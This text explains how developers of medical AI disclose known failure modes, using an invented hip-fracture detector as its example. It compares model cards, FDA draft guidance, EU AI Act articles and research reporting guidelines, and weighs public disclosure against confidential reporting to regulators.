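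Here is how each might describe the invented failure from the previous section, in which the edge of a plastic transfer board crosses the hip:

| Document | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Model card | "Version 1.4 can miss a fracture when the edge of a transfer board crosses the neck of the thigh bone. It missed 4 of 50 such fractures (8%, 95% interval 3–19%)." |
| Datasheet | "The original training set contained few X-rays with a transfer board. We added 300 for version 1.4." |
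| Instructions for use | "Remove the transfer board before the X-ray if this is safe. If a pale line crosses the hip, do not use a low score to rule out a fracture." |
| Technical file | The whole register entry, with the 50 test cases, the results for each version, the experiment on the cause, and the name of the person who accepted the risk |

The instructions leave out the 8% because a doctor reading one X-ray cannot do much with it. A buyer can use it to compare two products, so it belongs on the model card. A sentence such as "performance may be reduced on images of poor quality" would help little in any of the four documents, because it doesn't identify the condition, the size of the problem or the remedy.

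All four documents should name the model version. When the failure returned in version 1.5, the model card for version 1.4 would have been wrong for anyone who had updated. It seems safest to write all the descriptions from the same register entry, so that reopening the entry prompts someone to check them.

### The FDA's draft guidance

In the United States, the most detailed advice on disclosing the weaknesses of medical AI is FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). It covers what a manufacturer should send to the agency when applying to sell a device, tell users, and make public. These recommendations are not binding, since FDA guidance uses "should" for what the agency suggests but does not require.

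FDA asks manufacturers to describe "all known limitations" in the labelling, which includes the instructions for use. These include limitations too mild for a formal warning. For example, if the training data included only a few patients with a rare form of a disease, users may want to know this when the model's output suggests that form.

The agency asks manufacturers to report performance for subgroups defined by patient characteristics, disease severity, clinical site and the equipment that collected the data, such as the brand of camera. Every estimate should have a confidence interval. A manufacturer that makes a specific claim about a subgroup needs enough cases to support it statistically. For other subgroups, it needs only a reasonable number of patients, so the agency would accept some wide intervals.

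Manufacturers should describe any software that checks the inputs and explain how they treated missing data. They may clean their training data, but should process the test data only as the finished product will. If losing an input could stop the device from producing an output, they should explain the effect in the labelling.

FDA also warns that a strict quality gate can make a model look more accurate by discarding good but difficult images. The agency recommends reporting the share of discarded cases and recalculating the results, counting each one as an error.

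The draft's worked example falls short of this advice. The model card for its fictional model, which screens electrocardiograms for a heart condition, excludes recordings with corrupt or missing leads without giving their number. The model finds 4,200 of 5,000 patients with the condition, a sensitivity of 84%. Suppose the study had excluded 3,000 recordings for this reason, about 11% of the total, and 600 of them came from patients with the condition. If the model had missed all 600, its sensitivity would have been 4,200 / 5,600 = 75%. The study required the lower end of the confidence interval to be at least 75%, so the model would have failed.

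FDA's blank model card includes a line for "Known biases or failure modes", but the completed example card has no such entry. Its closest equivalents are a general statement that bias or unsupported inputs can cause errors, and a note that only 10% of participants were under 40. A manufacturer that copied the example could leave users with no information about when the model fails.

The guidance may also change or be dropped. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put the final version on its B-list, for documents that FDA intended to publish "as resources permit". The agency's web page still listed it as a draft in mid-July 2026. MedTech Dive quotes Tarver, head of the agency's device centre, as saying that staff were considering comments so that they could issue a final version. But according to Mondaq's *FDA "Cuts Red Tape" On Clinical Decision Support Software And Wearable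 Products*, Makary, then FDA commissioner, planned in January 2026 to eliminate at least half of the agency's software and digital health guidances and had not said which. Taylor's (2026) *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* reports that AI guidance is among the priorities for fiscal year 2027, which could mean this document or another one.

In the US, manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions to FDA. The agency can also set *special controls*, which are mandatory requirements for one type of device. The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026) lists an order that adds such controls to the federal rules for software that analyses images from swallowable cameras. These controls address risks including algorithm failure and false positives. A developer therefore needs to check the rules for its own type of device as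 well as the general guidance.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires disclosure for "high-risk" systems. A hip-fracture detector would probably count as one, because EU law generally requires an outside body to assess such medical software before sale. Cars come under separate vehicle-approval law, so the articles below do not apply to them directly.

**Article 11 and Annex IV** require the provider, usually the developer, to write technical documentation before selling the system and to keep it up to date. Under Annex IV, the documentation must cover the system's capabilities and limitations, its accuracy for the groups of people it is meant for, foreseeable unintended outcomes, and specifications for the input data. It must also include test logs, along with test reports signed and dated by the people responsible. A well-kept register would supply much of this information.

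**Article 13** requires the instructions for the organisation using the system, such as a hospital, to state the expected accuracy and robustness and any known and foreseeable circumstances that could affect them. The instructions must also describe circumstances, including foreseeable misuse, that could put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk. Where appropriate, they must also give the system's performance for particular groups and specifications for its inputs.

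**Article 15** requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and how the provider measured it. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. The article sets no numerical limits, so it does not establish whether missing 8% of fractures with a board edge is acceptable.

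These duties are wider than FDA's request for known limitations because they cover what is "known and foreseeable." A manufacturer that must disclose only what it knows can shorten its list by testing less. Under Article 13, a provider that never tested its detector on blurred X-rays could still have to mention blur, because anyone in the field could foresee it.

The EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. EU medical device law already requires instructions to include any remaining risks, so a manufacturer cannot wait until 2028 to warn about a known failure.

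### Reporting guidelines for published studies

Researchers who publish a study of a medical model follow reporting guidelines that many journals ask for. CONSORT-AI (2020) covers randomised trials, and DECIDE-AI (2022) covers early, small-scale tests with real patients. CLAIM (updated in 2024) covers studies of AI in medical imaging, and TRIPOD+AI (2024) covers studies that develop or evaluate a prediction model.

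| Guideline | Errors | Poor or missing inputs |
|---|---|---|
| CONSORT-AI | Report any analysis of performance errors and how the team identified them, or justify not doing one | Explain how the team assessed and handled poor or unavailable inputs |
| DECIDE-AI | List significant errors, with their rate, apparent causes, possible effects on care, and whether anyone could correct them | Explain how the team handled missing and low-quality data |
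| CLAIM | Include a failure analysis of incorrect results | Explain how the team handled missing data |
| TRIPOD+AI | Report performance for key subgroups; no separate item for reviewing individual errors | Explain how the team handled missing data, and how future users should handle poor or missing inputs |

DECIDE-AI comes closest to requiring a register entry, since it calls for the cause and consequence of errors as well as a count. CONSORT-AI has a loophole, because a trial can comply without analysing errors if it explains why. An explanation is still better than reporting nothing, since readers can judge whether the reason is good.

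These guidelines could have helped with the hip-fracture study in Taiwan, which did not report how many tests it excluded for each reason. But they govern only what researchers report, so a study can follow every item without testing a model on any blurred X-rays.

### How much developers disclose in practice

When disclosure is voluntary, most developers say little about limitations. In *Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards characterizes documentation practice in AI*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) examined model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. About 17% of the cards had a completed section on limitations, compared with about 74% for training. The share with useful information on limitations could be even lower, because a section counts as complete even if it contains only a stock phrase.

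Like the cards, many of which describe hobby projects, the public summaries of authorised medical devices leave out a great deal. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) reviewed the summaries of 691 devices in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. Nearly half did not report the study design, and more than 95% gave no demographic information. *Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices* (2025) scored 1,012 devices on 17 points of transparency, and the average was 3.3.

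Without the demographic make-up of the test data, a hospital can't tell whether a device has been tested on patients like its own. But these reviews cover only public information, and FDA may have received much more. The devices also predate or barely overlap with the January 2025 draft, so the reviews can't show whether its advice has helped.

The usual route to the US market may contribute to the gaps. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI devices, most through a process in which the manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. In its summary, the manufacturer can make that comparison with overall sensitivity and specificity and easily leave out failure modes, especially if the older device's summary mentioned none.

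### Should developers publish every known failure?

The main argument for publishing known failures is that other hospitals can learn of them before their own patients are harmed. Suppose a hospital typically notices a pattern after its model misses three hip fractures. If 100 hospitals each have to notice it for themselves, 300 patients will have gone home with a broken hip. If the others quickly learn what the first hospital found, the number could be much closer to three.

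Publication also lets outsiders check a developer's account. They may find that a failure is more common than the developer thought, or that a fix does not work with another brand of X-ray machine. Publication helps developers of similar models too. Anyone building a melanoma detector can now test it on inked skin because the findings of the 2019 study were published.

**Liability.** Publishing a list of failures carries a legal risk, because the list could help prove that the developer knew about them. Secrecy offers limited protection, though, because a court can often order a company to hand over its internal records. Under the EU's new product liability directive, which covers software and applies to products sold from December 2026, a court can presume that a product was defective if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence. A company that warned its customers would also usually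 be in a better position than one that knew about the failures and didn't disclose them.

The more serious danger is that fear of liability discourages teams from looking for failures. A duty to disclose only known failures could make this worse. Asking developers to list the conditions they tested, and the important ones they did not, removes some of the advantage of not looking.

FDA warns that attackers could exploit a model's known biases. How much this matters depends on who would gain from a wrong output. A smuggler would gain from knowing which objects confuse a baggage scanner, so the developer should fix the problem before publishing it and keep the images that trigger it private. Hardly anyone would slide a transfer board under a patient to hide a fracture. The conditions behind most medical failures arise by accident, and keeping them secret mainly harms patients.

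The best objection to relying on disclosure seems to be that a manufacturer could mention a failure on page 60 of a manual and then blame the doctor who overlooked it. FDA partly accepts this objection, writing that telling users about a significant clinical risk may not be enough to control it. The Tesla investigation raises a similar problem with alerts.

A warning is a fair safeguard only if the user can recognise the condition and do something about it. A radiographer, for example, can see a transfer board and often remove it. Users can't watch for blur too slight to see, so the developer would have to improve the model or have such images rejected automatically.

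The team can also test the warning. It could give 20 doctors a set of X-rays that includes several with a board edge and a misleadingly low score, and count how often they wrongly rule out a fracture. If the doctors who have read the instructions make as many mistakes as those who have not, the warning isn't working. An on-screen message when the software detects a board might work better, and FDA recommends giving users information when they need it.

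The instructions should begin with the most severe failures that a user can act on, because someone reading a list of 40 failures can miss the two that could kill someone. FDA cites research showing that model cards increase users' trust. Greater trust is a benefit only if the card gives people a realistic idea of the model's weaknesses, which FDA's own completed example does not.

### Telling regulators in confidence

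A compromise is to give regulators the full record and the public a shorter version, which is roughly how both legal systems already work. FDA asks for a description detailed enough for a competent practitioner to build an equivalent model, but lets the manufacturer leave trade secrets and confidential commercial information out of the public summary. Under the AI Act, the authorities receive the technical documentation and must protect its confidentiality, while the hospital receives the instructions.

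Confidential disclosure to a regulator protects trade secrets and makes it harder for attackers to learn about weaknesses. A regulator that receives records from several manufacturers might also notice that all their detectors fail on the same kind of implant. But a hospital cannot avoid a failure that only the regulator knows about, and outside researchers cannot check whether the regulator was right to accept the risk. Regulators also have limited time and may miss an important entry in a file of several hundred pages.

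Confidentiality should therefore cover the details of how a model works, but rarely the fact that it fails. For the board edge, the developer could publish the condition, the 4 misses in 50, the model version and the advice to doctors. It could share the network design and the training data only with the regulator, along with patients' X-rays, which it may have no right to publish.

Developers could also share reports of the model's performance with the hospitals that use it. In FDA's worked example, every site can read anonymised reports of the model's successes and failures at the other sites, with enough information about each site to interpret them. A hospital about to start using portable X-ray machines could then look up how the model performed at a hospital that already has them.
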